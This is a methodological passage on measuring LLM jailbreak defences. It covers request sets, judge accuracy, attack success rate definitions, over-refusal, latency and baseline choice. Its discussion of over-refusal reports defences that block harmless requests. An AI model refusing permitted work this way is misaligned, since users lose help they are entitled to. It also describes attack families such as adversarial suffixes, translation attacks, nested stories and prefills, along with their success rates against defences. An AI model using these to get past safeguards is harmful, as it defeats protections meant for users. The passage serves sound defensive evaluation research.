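Published attack success rates (ASRs) for the same undefended model can differ widely, as they did for Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI. An ASR depends on the requests, the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts, so a tester has to keep all four the same for every defence in the comparison. The tester also has to measure how much delay each defence adds and how often it refuses harmless requests, because any system can look safe by refusing more.

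### Choosing the harmful requests

Papers on defences often use these four public sets:

| Set | Harmful requests | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Many near-duplicates |
| HarmBench | 400 in the test set | Mixed categories that need different judging |
| JailbreakBench | 100, with 100 matched harmless ones | Small, and partly drawn from the two sets above |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Limited to requests that leading models already refused |

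A language model generated the AdvBench requests, and many of them ask for the same thing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the requests were near-duplicates at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a GSM8K maths sample of the same size. A model that refuses one of the bomb-making requests will probably refuse the other 23, so AdvBench provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

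Many researchers therefore use a subset of 50 requests without the duplicates, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) did in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The smaller sample makes the results less precise. Five successes out of 50 give an ASR of 10%, but the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. With no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a set of requests and tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the requests fall into standard, contextual, copyright and multimodal categories. Contextual requests place the harmful aim in a realistic situation. Copyright requests need a separate check because a judge that looks for dangerous instructions may miss copied text. Papers reporting HarmBench results should therefore state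 which categories they used.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wrote 55% of the requests in *JailbreakBench* themselves and took 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. A defence tuned on AdvBench may therefore have been tuned on some of the test requests. The set's main advantage is that each harmful request has a harmless partner on the same topic, so a defence that reacts only to the topic will refuse both. In one pair, the harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless one is for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations.

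Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT from specific questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes the answers easy to check, but the set therefore doesn't test for rare or highly dangerous knowledge.

Some other sets include requests that aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other prompts may be behaving correctly, yet the test counts each answer as a successful attack.

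Plain requests, sent without an attack, are also becoming too easy a test. Nguyen and colleagues' graded judge found no harmful answers from Llama 2 or Qwen3-8B on the 50 AdvBench requests, though Vicuna's rate was 24%. In Luo and Han's tests, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to only 7% of plain JailbreakBench requests, even with five attempts at each. StrongREJECT left little room for improvement from the start because of how Souly and colleagues selected its requests. Ri and colleagues found the standard sets nearly saturated for the reasoning models they studied and used 2,500 prompts from harder sets. The standard sets still show differences between defences when an attack accompanies the requests.

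To deal with saturation, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) filtered about 12,000 prompts for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models, ranked them by how many models answered safely, and had reviewers choose 264. This leaves room for scores to improve, but the resulting rates don't show how often models fail on ordinary harmful requests.

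The choice of request set can matter as much as the choice of defence. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) applied the same attacks, model and judge to requests from two sets. The model did not refuse 58.1% of the attacks based on MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% of those based on AdvBench. Adjusting for the types of harm reduced the gap from 15.3 to 11.4 percentage points, and the adjusted gap was no longer clearly different from zero.

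### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same prompts against every defence, usually ones prepared against an undefended model. An adaptive attack takes account of the defence under test. Results on fixed attacks often do not hold for adaptive ones. Chao and colleagues point out that prompts transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR.

Fixed attacks are still useful because they require few resources and are easy to repeat, but the average result can depend mostly on which attacks the tester included. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 prompts with a gibberish suffix and 100 fluent attack prompts. The filter blocked all the suffix prompts and none of the fluent ones. A test with equal numbers of both would give a block rate of 50%, and one with nine suffix prompts for every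 fluent prompt would give 90%. Papers should therefore report results for each attack family separately.

An attack's success rate also depends on how much search went into it. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each attack on a defended model from the prompts that had worked best on the undefended one, then searched further. The attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a model with a safety reminder and 74% of the time against one with no defence. This doesn't show that the reminder made the model less safe, because the attacks against the reminder used more search.

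A test should also include the same requests without an attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the models did not understand the disguised requests. A low ASR can therefore result from a model's confusion, which reading a sample of the answers would reveal.

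### Judging the answers

The judge classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 prompts and answers, including 100 harmless examples from XSTest.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Safe answers counted as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
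| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Keyword matching flagged most of the safe answers as harmful because they contained no listed refusal phrase. Llama Guard missed most of the harmful answers. The same defence, giving the same answers, could therefore look weak under keyword matching and strong under Llama Guard.

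Graded judges try to measure how much an answer would help someone cause harm. In StrongREJECT, a language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, the score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness. Ratings of 4 and 5 give 0.875, and two ratings of 1 give 0. The rescaling is easy to overlook, and Nguyen and colleagues found it missing from the equation in the thesis behind their study. Without it, every answer that isn't a refusal would score at least 1 and pass a threshold of 0.5.

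Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with the median ratings of five people on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier each overstated it by about 0.01. Keyword matching's ranking of the 17 attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place the less effective attacks higher. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

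One answer from Nguyen and colleagues' tests shows how judges can disagree. They translated a request for a letter of false accusations to someone's employer into a language with little training data, and Vicuna only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, but under StrongREJECT's criteria it should score close to zero because it provides no letter. The third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, counted 40 of Vicuna's 50 answers under this attack as successes. Since 31 of the 50 were translations of the request, the classifier must have accepted at least 21 of them.

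Model judges can make a different error when a refusal includes an explanation. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model judge with people on 500 answers from audio-language models. The judge missed three unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. Keyword matching would normally score these answers correctly. Defences that encourage long, explanatory refusals may therefore score worse with such a judge than those that return a single fixed sentence.

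Some researchers combine several judges. Ri and colleagues used four guard models and labelled an answer a refusal if at least three classified it as one. They counted a two–two tie as compliance, which raises the ASR on harmful requests and lowers the over-refusal rate on harmless ones. Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

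### Why high agreement can be misleading

When most answers in a test are obvious refusals, a judge can score well by getting those right. Bin Safi had eight judges label the same 900 answers from one model as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The judges labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the answers as compliance. On a second model's answers, Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time. The reference judge had labelled 71.6% of those answers as refusals, so a judge that called everything a refusal would have agreed almost as often.

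The smaller judges mostly labelled harmful answers as evasive. Bin Safi suggests that they reacted to an answer's fictional or historical framing and overlooked its harmful content. Counting how often a judge uses each label is an easy way to detect this problem.

Judges may also be less accurate on answers produced by attacks than in their original tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of the labels, about 22%, marked the answer as harmful. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts fit its other figures. The sample came partly from attacks that generate thousands of answers, so the 22% does not measure how often the classifier's flags are correct in ordinary tests.

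*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If a judge reports an ASR of 60% and only half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected ASR is 30%. This corrects for false positives but not for harmful answers the judge missed. In a smaller check by Bin Safi, people labelled more answers as compliant than the reference judge did. For one model, people labelled 27.1% as compliant and the judge labelled 16.5%. A tester should therefore have people check samples of both flagged and unflagged answers.

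*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that works well on violent requests may need a separate check before anyone uses it on financial ones.

### Counting attempts

Researchers use "attack success rate" for at least three different quantities. Luo and Han define them as follows. Let $I_{d,n}$ be 1 if attempt $n$ on request $d$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, with $D$ requests and $N$ attempts on each. The average rate is

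$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{DN}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} I_{d,n}.$$

The best-of-N rate counts a request as successful if any attempt on it succeeds:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{n} I_{d,n}.$$

The ensemble rate does the same over $V$ variants of an attack, such as different wordings:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{v} I_{d,v}.$$

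Suppose a tester makes five attempts on each of four requests, and the numbers of successes are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, but the best-of-5 rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Now suppose one variant succeeds on the first and second requests and another on the second and third. Each variant has an attack success rate of 50%, but together they succeed on 3 out of 4 requests, so the ensemble rate is 75%.

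If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt to get a harmful response has an independent probability $p$ of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and 63% for 100. A defence that seems nearly perfect against a single attempt can therefore fail against a user who keeps asking.

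The 63% figure assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of success on each attempt. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the average rate and the best-of-100 rate are both 1%. An average of 1% can therefore go with a best-of-100 rate anywhere from 1% to 63%, so the tester has to measure the best-of-100 rate directly.

The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, then over 100 attempts it would report a success for 63% of the requests that the model never answered. Sampling more answers finds more rare failures but also produces more false alarms, so someone should check the flagged answers in any best-of-N test.

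### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the test must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

Their example of a failure of the first condition is a study that compared two attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat, with ASRs of 89% and 31%. The attack with the higher ASR had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the other had one. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success. The figures therefore don't show which attack was better.

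Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repeated sampling can achieve alone by sending 160 prompts to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack. With 50 answers per prompt at a high temperature, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 83%. Another study had reported 88% for its best attack on the same model and prompts, also counting a prompt as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. The judges differed slightly, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but a comparison of attacks or defences should include plain requests with the same number of attempts.

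The second condition can fail even when the two rates have the same definition. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, a judge will on average report

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers it catches and FPR is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. Suppose two defended models both give harmful answers 50% of the time. On the first model's answers, the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. It reports an ASR of 60%. On the second model's answers, the shares are 76% and 16%, and it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but one defence appears to be 14 points better.

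This matters especially when testing defences, because a defence often changes the style or length of answers. Using the same judge throughout is therefore not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and a tester should do the same for each defence.

### How much results vary

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models in October 2026. Translation into languages with little training data had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) of the eight when scored by keyword matching, at 96.0%, but the lowest when scored by a graded judge using StrongREJECT's criteria, at 2.7%.

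Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. In the main test on Vicuna, a nested-story attack had one answer per request and succeeded 32% of the time. A rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded 64% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues gave both attacks at most five answers, the nested-story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. They also reduced the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change.

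They then asked Llama 2 each of the 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, with no attack and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The ASR had been 0% under all three judges with one answer per request. With 100 answers, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the fine-tuned classifier and 50% under the graded judge. An informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. The model therefore does seem to give harmful answers occasionally, though keyword matching greatly exaggerates how often. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and did not claim that the differences were statistically significant.

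In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured smaller sources of variation. Their judge, an automatic grader set to a temperature of zero, gave a different harmful-or-safe label in 4.7% of repeated gradings of the same text. They also graded one full set of answers several times, split the gradings into two groups and took the majority label in each. Between 1% and 8% of the majority labels still differed between the groups, depending on the defence. Two defences with identical answers could therefore appear to differ by a few percentage points. To prevent this, they gave identical texts the same label wherever they appeared.

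The protected model also changed 6.3% of its answers between runs, even with greedy decoding and identical prompts. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, tiny differences in how the computer groups its calculations can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs. Greedy decoding therefore reduces variation but doesn't guarantee an identical answer.

The judge refused to rate 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. A second judge considered 167 of the 240 harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences. An automatic test needs a separate label for answers the judge refuses to rate, and someone has to resolve them.

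Comparing defences request by request can reveal differences despite this noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that voting over altered copies of a prompt, as in SmoothLLM, reduced the ASR from 74% to 65%. The confidence intervals of the two rates overlapped slightly. But of 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it, an imbalance that chance alone would rarely produce.

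Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published success rates for the attacks in their benchmark. They give several reasons:

- Some studies count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while others require a real attempt to comply or an answer that achieves the harmful aim.
- Studies with similar definitions can still use different judges.
- Older models were sometimes more vulnerable than current ones.
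- Attacks optimised for one model do not always work on others.

A failed replication therefore doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. But copying a number from an older paper is a poor substitute for running the method again.

Their own judge, an ensemble of language models, also had high error rates. On a human-labelled set of answers given under attack, it missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers. At those error rates, the measured unsafe rate on the whole benchmark would have been at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe models. The measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on the benchmark than on the labelled set, possibly because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Error rates from one set of answers therefore can't simply be used to correct results from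 another.

### Needless refusals

The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so a difference of two percentage points between defences is five prompts. OR-Bench also contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Alotaibi and Ahmed used 400 of them to check their results on JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

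The choice of judge also affects the count of needless refusals, as SafeDecoding's XSTest results with keyword matching showed. The count should include every refusal a user would see, whether it comes from the model or a filter.

Thresholds that work on one set of harmless requests may not work on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. When they ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83% of harmless test prompts. The estimate from measuring each safeguard separately was 60%. Safeguards that will be used together therefore need to be tested together, even if their individual error rates are known.

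Evaluators can also test harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train a model to recognise the signs of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even if the request is harmless. Such a model would do well in an ordinary attack test but might refuse an innocent request for a role-play story.

### Answer quality

A defence can also make answers worse without refusing. Besides MT-Bench, researchers use AlpacaEval to measure this. It has a judge compare each answer with one from a reference model and reports how often the tested model wins. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so researchers usually report the length-controlled version. This fits a statistical model of the judge's choices, with separate terms for the quality of the two models, the length of the answers and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets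 the length term to zero:

$$\text{win rate} = 100\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sigma\bigl(Q + 0 + D_x\bigr).$$

$Q$ is the quality term, $D_x$ is the difficulty term for instruction $x$, $n$ is the number of instructions and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance of winning is 50% when $Q + D_x$ is 0 and about 40% when it is −0.4. The adjustment matters for defences that can lengthen answers, such as Self-Reminder.

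Luo and Han report quality as a percentage change from the undefended model, so a fall in the win rate from 40% to 36% counts as a 10% loss, although the difference is only four percentage points. Papers should give both rates to prevent confusion.

General scores can hide damage to a particular skill, as SafeDecoding's maths results showed. Damage to the model can also make a defence look safer. StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague and incoherent answers, so a defence that makes every answer incoherent would have a low attack success rate. A quality test on harmless requests would reveal the damage.

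### Delay

Time to first token is how long the user waits before the answer begins. Time per token is the average time between later tokens. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the total time is

$$T = t_{\text{first}} + (n-1)\,t_{\text{token}}.$$

The next table uses invented figures for a 500-token answer. Without a defence, the first token takes 0.3 seconds and each later one 0.02 seconds. The input guard takes 0.2 seconds and the output guard 0.5 seconds. The decoding method doubles the time for each later token.

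| Defence | First token shown after | Answer complete after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Input guard | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Decoding method | 0.3 s | 20.3 s |
| Output guard | 10.8 s | 10.8 s |

The output guard adds only about 5% to the total time, but the user waits more than ten seconds to see anything. The decoding method starts as quickly as the undefended model but takes twice as long to finish. Measuring overhead therefore requires both the time until the user sees output and the total time.

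Testers should measure delay on harmless requests that every system answers, using the same hardware and answer length. Refusals are usually short, so a defence that refuses more often can appear faster. Averages can also hide occasional long waits, such as when a method pauses an answer to run a second model. Reporting a high percentile, such as the 95th, alongside the median helps show these waits. If a method can delete text, testers should measure the time to the first token that the user keeps.

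### Comparing defences at equal over-refusal

Ri and colleagues describe a tension between the ASR and the ORR. When they switched on reasoning in four models, none improved on both measures. Three complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both. Judged by the ASR alone, the first three models would have seemed less safe and the fourth safer.

Suppose a tester compares two defences on single attempts and gets these results:

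| System | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60% | 5% |
| Defence A | 30% | 10% |
| Defence B | 10% | 25% |

Defence B has the lower ASR, but it refuses far more harmless requests. Switching it on for only a random quarter of requests would bring its ORR down to 10% (5% plus a quarter of the 20-point increase), but its ASR would then be 47.5% (60% minus a quarter of the 50-point reduction). Defence A has an ASR of only 30% at the same ORR.

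A defence that works this way is unsuitable for deployment because a user could try again. The calculation shows only that a low attack success rate (ASR) may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Many defences have a threshold or strength setting, which allows a better comparison. The tester adjusts each defence on one set of harmless requests until they all refuse the same share, say 10%. The tester then measures the ASR and ORR on new requests, because the refusal rate may not be exactly the same on them. Repeating this at 5% and 20% shows whether the ranking depends on how many needless refusals an operator will accept. For example, defence B might do worse than A at 10% but better at 20%.

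Some methods have no such setting, and the undefended model may already refuse more than the chosen share. In either case, the tester can report the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals for every system. If one defence is better on both, the ranking is clear. Otherwise, the choice depends on how the operator weighs one against the other.

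## Choosing older methods as baselines and reproducing them faithfully

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 compare new defences with methods from 2023 and 2024, which were built for weaker models and fewer kinds of attack. These comparisons can still be informative, but their value depends on which older methods researchers pick and how closely they reproduce them.

### Why researchers still run the older methods

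The older methods take little work or compute to set up. Self-Reminder needs only a few sentences of text, and SafeDecoding's expert model trains in under a minute. The materials are also public. For their tests of 15 defences, Luo and Han copied the Self-Reminder text from the original paper and took three other prompt defences from their creators' code repositories.

Some of the older methods also give similar results across papers. In the SafeDecoding paper, Self-Reminder reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna to 42% for suffix attacks and 70% for the genetic algorithm attack. Two years later, Shen and colleagues used a different judge and measured 40% and 70%. A tester who runs the same experiment and gets 80% and 20% has reason to look for a mistake. Results for paraphrasing varied more, from 20% and 70% in the first paper to 38% and 52% in the second, perhaps because they depend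 on which model rewords the request.

A shared baseline also helps readers compare defences that were tested in different papers but never against each other. If one new defence lowers the ASR 30 points further than Self-Reminder and another only 10 points further, the first is probably stronger, provided the models, attacks and judges were similar.

Habit also affects which baselines researchers choose. Hazimeh and colleagues write that they chose theirs by following earlier work on the same type of model. Reviewers probably strengthen this habit, because they may ask why a paper omits a method that similar papers included, though it is hard to know how much this affects the choice.

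### Which baselines recent papers use

The table lists the baselines from six papers.

| New method | Prompt methods and self-checks | Decoding and steering methods | Guard models and trained defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-Depth Alignment (2025) | Self-Examination | – | Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian 3.3, training for deeper refusals |
| SafeRemind (2026) | – | SafeInfer | SafeChain |
| NGSD (2026) | Paraphrasing, Self-Reminder, Self-Examination | SafeDecoding, SSD | – |
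| TrajGuard (2026) | Goal Prioritization | – | Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, Self-Guard |
| TERM (2026) | – | ROSE, Self-CD, Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical, InferAligner, CAST, AdaSteer | – |
| ReFuse (2026) | Self-Reminder, RPO | DiffuGuard | – |

Goal Prioritization prompts the model to put safety before helpfulness, and RPO adds a learned string of text to the prompt. Self-Guard trains a model to review its own answers, and SafeChain trains a reasoning model on examples of safe reasoning. The last row covers diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill in many tokens in parallel. DiffuGuard changes how these models fill in the answer. ReFuse, the detector that Hazimeh and colleagues propose, reads the hidden states before the model fills in any tokens.

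No baseline appears in more than two of the six papers. Self-Reminder, Self-Examination and Llama Guard each appear twice, though the two papers with Llama Guard use different versions of it. SafeDecoding appears once, but the papers on SSD and SafeInfer ran it too. None of TERM's seven baselines appears in any other row, so readers cannot use a shared baseline to compare TERM with the other five new methods.

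### Do old baselines make new methods look strong?

One objection to using older methods as baselines is that weak ones are easy to beat. In Luo and Han's tests, RPO reduced attack success by only 2% on average and lowered answer quality by 16%. A new method that beat RPO by 50 points in those tests would have shown little more than that it was better than having no defence.

Researchers can also weaken a good baseline by how they run it. In the TrajGuard tests, for example, Liu and colleagues gave the guard models only the prompts.

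But a simple baseline can also show whether a complicated method is worth using. Hazimeh and colleagues tested Self-Reminder on three diffusion models with nine kinds of harmful prompt. The table gives the average ASR, followed by the share of harmless XSTest prompts the models refused.

| Defence | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% / 12.2% | 61.1% / 10.0% | 44.3% / 28.3% |
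| DiffuGuard | 46.1% / 13.3% | 44.7% / 12.2% | 19.7% / 49.0% |
| RPO | 43.5% / 28.3% | 42.5% / 28.3% | 17.3% / 58.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.4% / 20.6% | 26.6% / 20.6% | 13.9% / 27.5% |
| ReFuse | 3.3% / 15.6% | 4.0% / 15.6% | 13.2% / 33.3% |

Self-Reminder, a 2023 method, had a lower attack success rate (ASR) on all three models than DiffuGuard, a method designed for diffusion models. ReFuse did far better than both on the two LLaDA models. On Dream-7B, however, ReFuse's ASR was less than one point below Self-Reminder's, and it refused more harmless prompts. Without Self-Reminder in the table, ReFuse would seem to have a clear lead on Dream-7B.

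ReFuse and Self-Reminder also have opposite strengths on Dream-7B that the averages don't show. Attacks that rewrite a request and nest it in another task succeeded 87% of the time against ReFuse and 9% against Self-Reminder. An attack designed for diffusion models succeeded 23% of the time against ReFuse and 89% against Self-Reminder. Combining them might therefore work better than using either alone, though Hazimeh and colleagues did not test this.

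Shen and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 are similar. With 40-token harmful prefills, the ASR was 46.4% without a defence, 3.6% with NGSD and 2.7% with Self-Reminder. NGSD's extra machinery helped on this model mainly by reducing side effects on usefulness. With NGSD, the model solved 78.8% of GSM8K maths problems and handled 21.8% of XSTest prompts wrongly, compared with 69.1% and 32.4% with Self-Reminder.

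The objection and the reply can both be right, because an old, simple method belongs in the comparison but should not be the only baseline.

### CASCADE's test of baseline strength

Most figures for older methods come from researchers who are promoting a new one. Luo and Han's CASCADE study, published in September 2026, had no new defence of this kind to promote, although it did aim to find good combinations. It had four steps:

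1. Run 19 attacks on six undefended models and choose five strong, varied ones.
2. Measure how much each of the 15 defences, and many combinations of them, reduces answer quality. At each stage, keep the four best single defences and the four best combinations of each size.
3. Test the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.
4. Combine good defences from different stages and test them again.

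SmoothLLM does not appear in the attack results because it did not rank in the top four for answer quality in step 2. Its absence is therefore not evidence of how well it stops attacks.

The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, and the HarmBench classifier judged the answers. Each attack had between 5 and 80 attempts per request, depending on its type, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each attack, Luo and Han calculated the proportional cut in the ASR,

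$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}},$$

and averaged it over the attacks and models. A fall from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% cut.

| Defence | Text it acts on | Average cut in ASR | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Request | 2% | −16.3% |
| ICD, ten examples | Request | 12% | −1.5% |
| Self-Reminder | Request | 18% | −6.7% |
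| Perplexity filter | Request | 19% | −8.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Request and answer | 67% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard | Request and answer | 71% | −6.8% |
| WildGuard | Request | 80% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | Request | 87% | −9.6% |
| Five guard models and Self-Reminder | Both | 97% | −9.2% |

Guard models were much stronger than the prompt methods, so a paper that tests only against Self-Reminder and ICD leaves out the most effective low-compute alternative. The choice of guard model also matters, because another guard, YuFeng-XGuard, achieved only a 16% cut when it read the request and answer.

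ASR varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The next table shows the ASR on Vicuna, where a request again counts as a success if any attempt worked.

| Defence | Suffix | Suffix with template | Answer-style rules | Request hidden among tasks | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Self-Reminder | 59% | 100% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
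| ICD, ten examples | 68% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| WildGuard, request | 3% | 0% | 2% | 23% | 60% |
| WildGuard, request and answer | 14% | 24% | 9% | 65% | 38% |

The perplexity filter's 19% average comes from stopping nearly all of the plain suffix attacks and none of the others. It could have looked anywhere from useless to excellent, depending on how many suffix attacks were tested. Almost 10 of the 12 points in ICD's average also come from one result, a drop in the plain suffix attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 94% to 1%. On the same test, Self-Reminder cut the success rate from 94% to 3%, which contributes more than half of its 18 points.

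A tester should try a guard model both on the request alone and on the request with the answer. WildGuard caught more of the hidden requests when given the request alone, but more of the rewriting attacks when also given the answer.

The large number of attempts also makes the prompt methods look weaker. Luo and Han also published results for a single run of each attack. Averaging those in the same way gives a reduction of about 29% for Self-Reminder and 19% for ICD.

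The strongest combinations also worked on newer models. On 200 HarmBench requests, the combination in the last row of the first table cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But it also blocked about 8% of harmless XSTest prompts, while none were blocked without a defence. The percentage cuts need some care because the average weights every attack equally, although undefended success rates on GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 2% to 74%. Stopping an attack that worked on four of the 200 requests counts as much as stopping one that worked on 148.

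The two measures of harm to ordinary users also disagree. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together blocked only 1.2% of XSTest prompts, yet answer quality on AlpacaEval fell by 6% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10% on Gemini. Since these guards can only block a request, not change an answer, they may have blocked a larger share of ordinary instructions than of sensitive-sounding ones. Variation in the scoring could also explain part of the fall. Counting the blocked AlpacaEval requests would show whether blocking explains the fall.

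CASCADE has two gaps that matter when choosing baselines. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, so none targets a particular defence. They also left out decoding methods, so the study does not show whether SafeDecoding is stronger than WildGuard.

### Other broad comparisons

Luo and Han also summarise earlier comparisons. *PandaGuard* (2025) ran 19 attacks against nine defences. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), ran nine attacks against nine guardrails and compared their security, efficiency and utility. Both found that no defence was best everywhere. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) is another broad benchmark of attacks, defences and evaluation methods, and is one of the sources for CASCADE's six-stage scheme.

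According to Luo and Han, none of these studies tested combinations of defences. A tester can still use the studies to shortlist baselines and check whether a method's reputation comes only from its creators' paper.

### How reproductions drift

Researchers who rerun an older method often change it, sometimes without noticing. When Hazimeh and colleagues ran Self-Reminder on LLaDA and Dream, they told the models to be "a responsible ChatGPT". The reminder was originally written for ChatGPT, so the copy is faithful in one sense, but it gives the models the wrong name. It still worked better than DiffuGuard, and a version with the right name might do better or worse. Running both versions on a small set of requests would be an easy way to check.

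Luo and Han's version of ICD used ten example refusals, while its creators used one or two. According to its creators' theory, more examples should strengthen the method. Yet on Vicuna, Luo and Han's version reduced the ASR for suffix attacks only from 93% to 68%, whereas two examples reduced it from 60% to 4% in the original test. The attack probably explains much of this difference, since some of Luo and Han's suffixes came from Vicuna itself and each request had 15 attempts. Both the defence and the attack changed, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the extra examples.

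The order of the methods can also matter. For the suffix attack with a template on GPT-3.5, the ASR was 22% when Luo and Han applied ICD before Self-Reminder, but 78% in the opposite order. A paper that reports only "ICD plus Self-Reminder" therefore doesn't give enough information to repeat the test.

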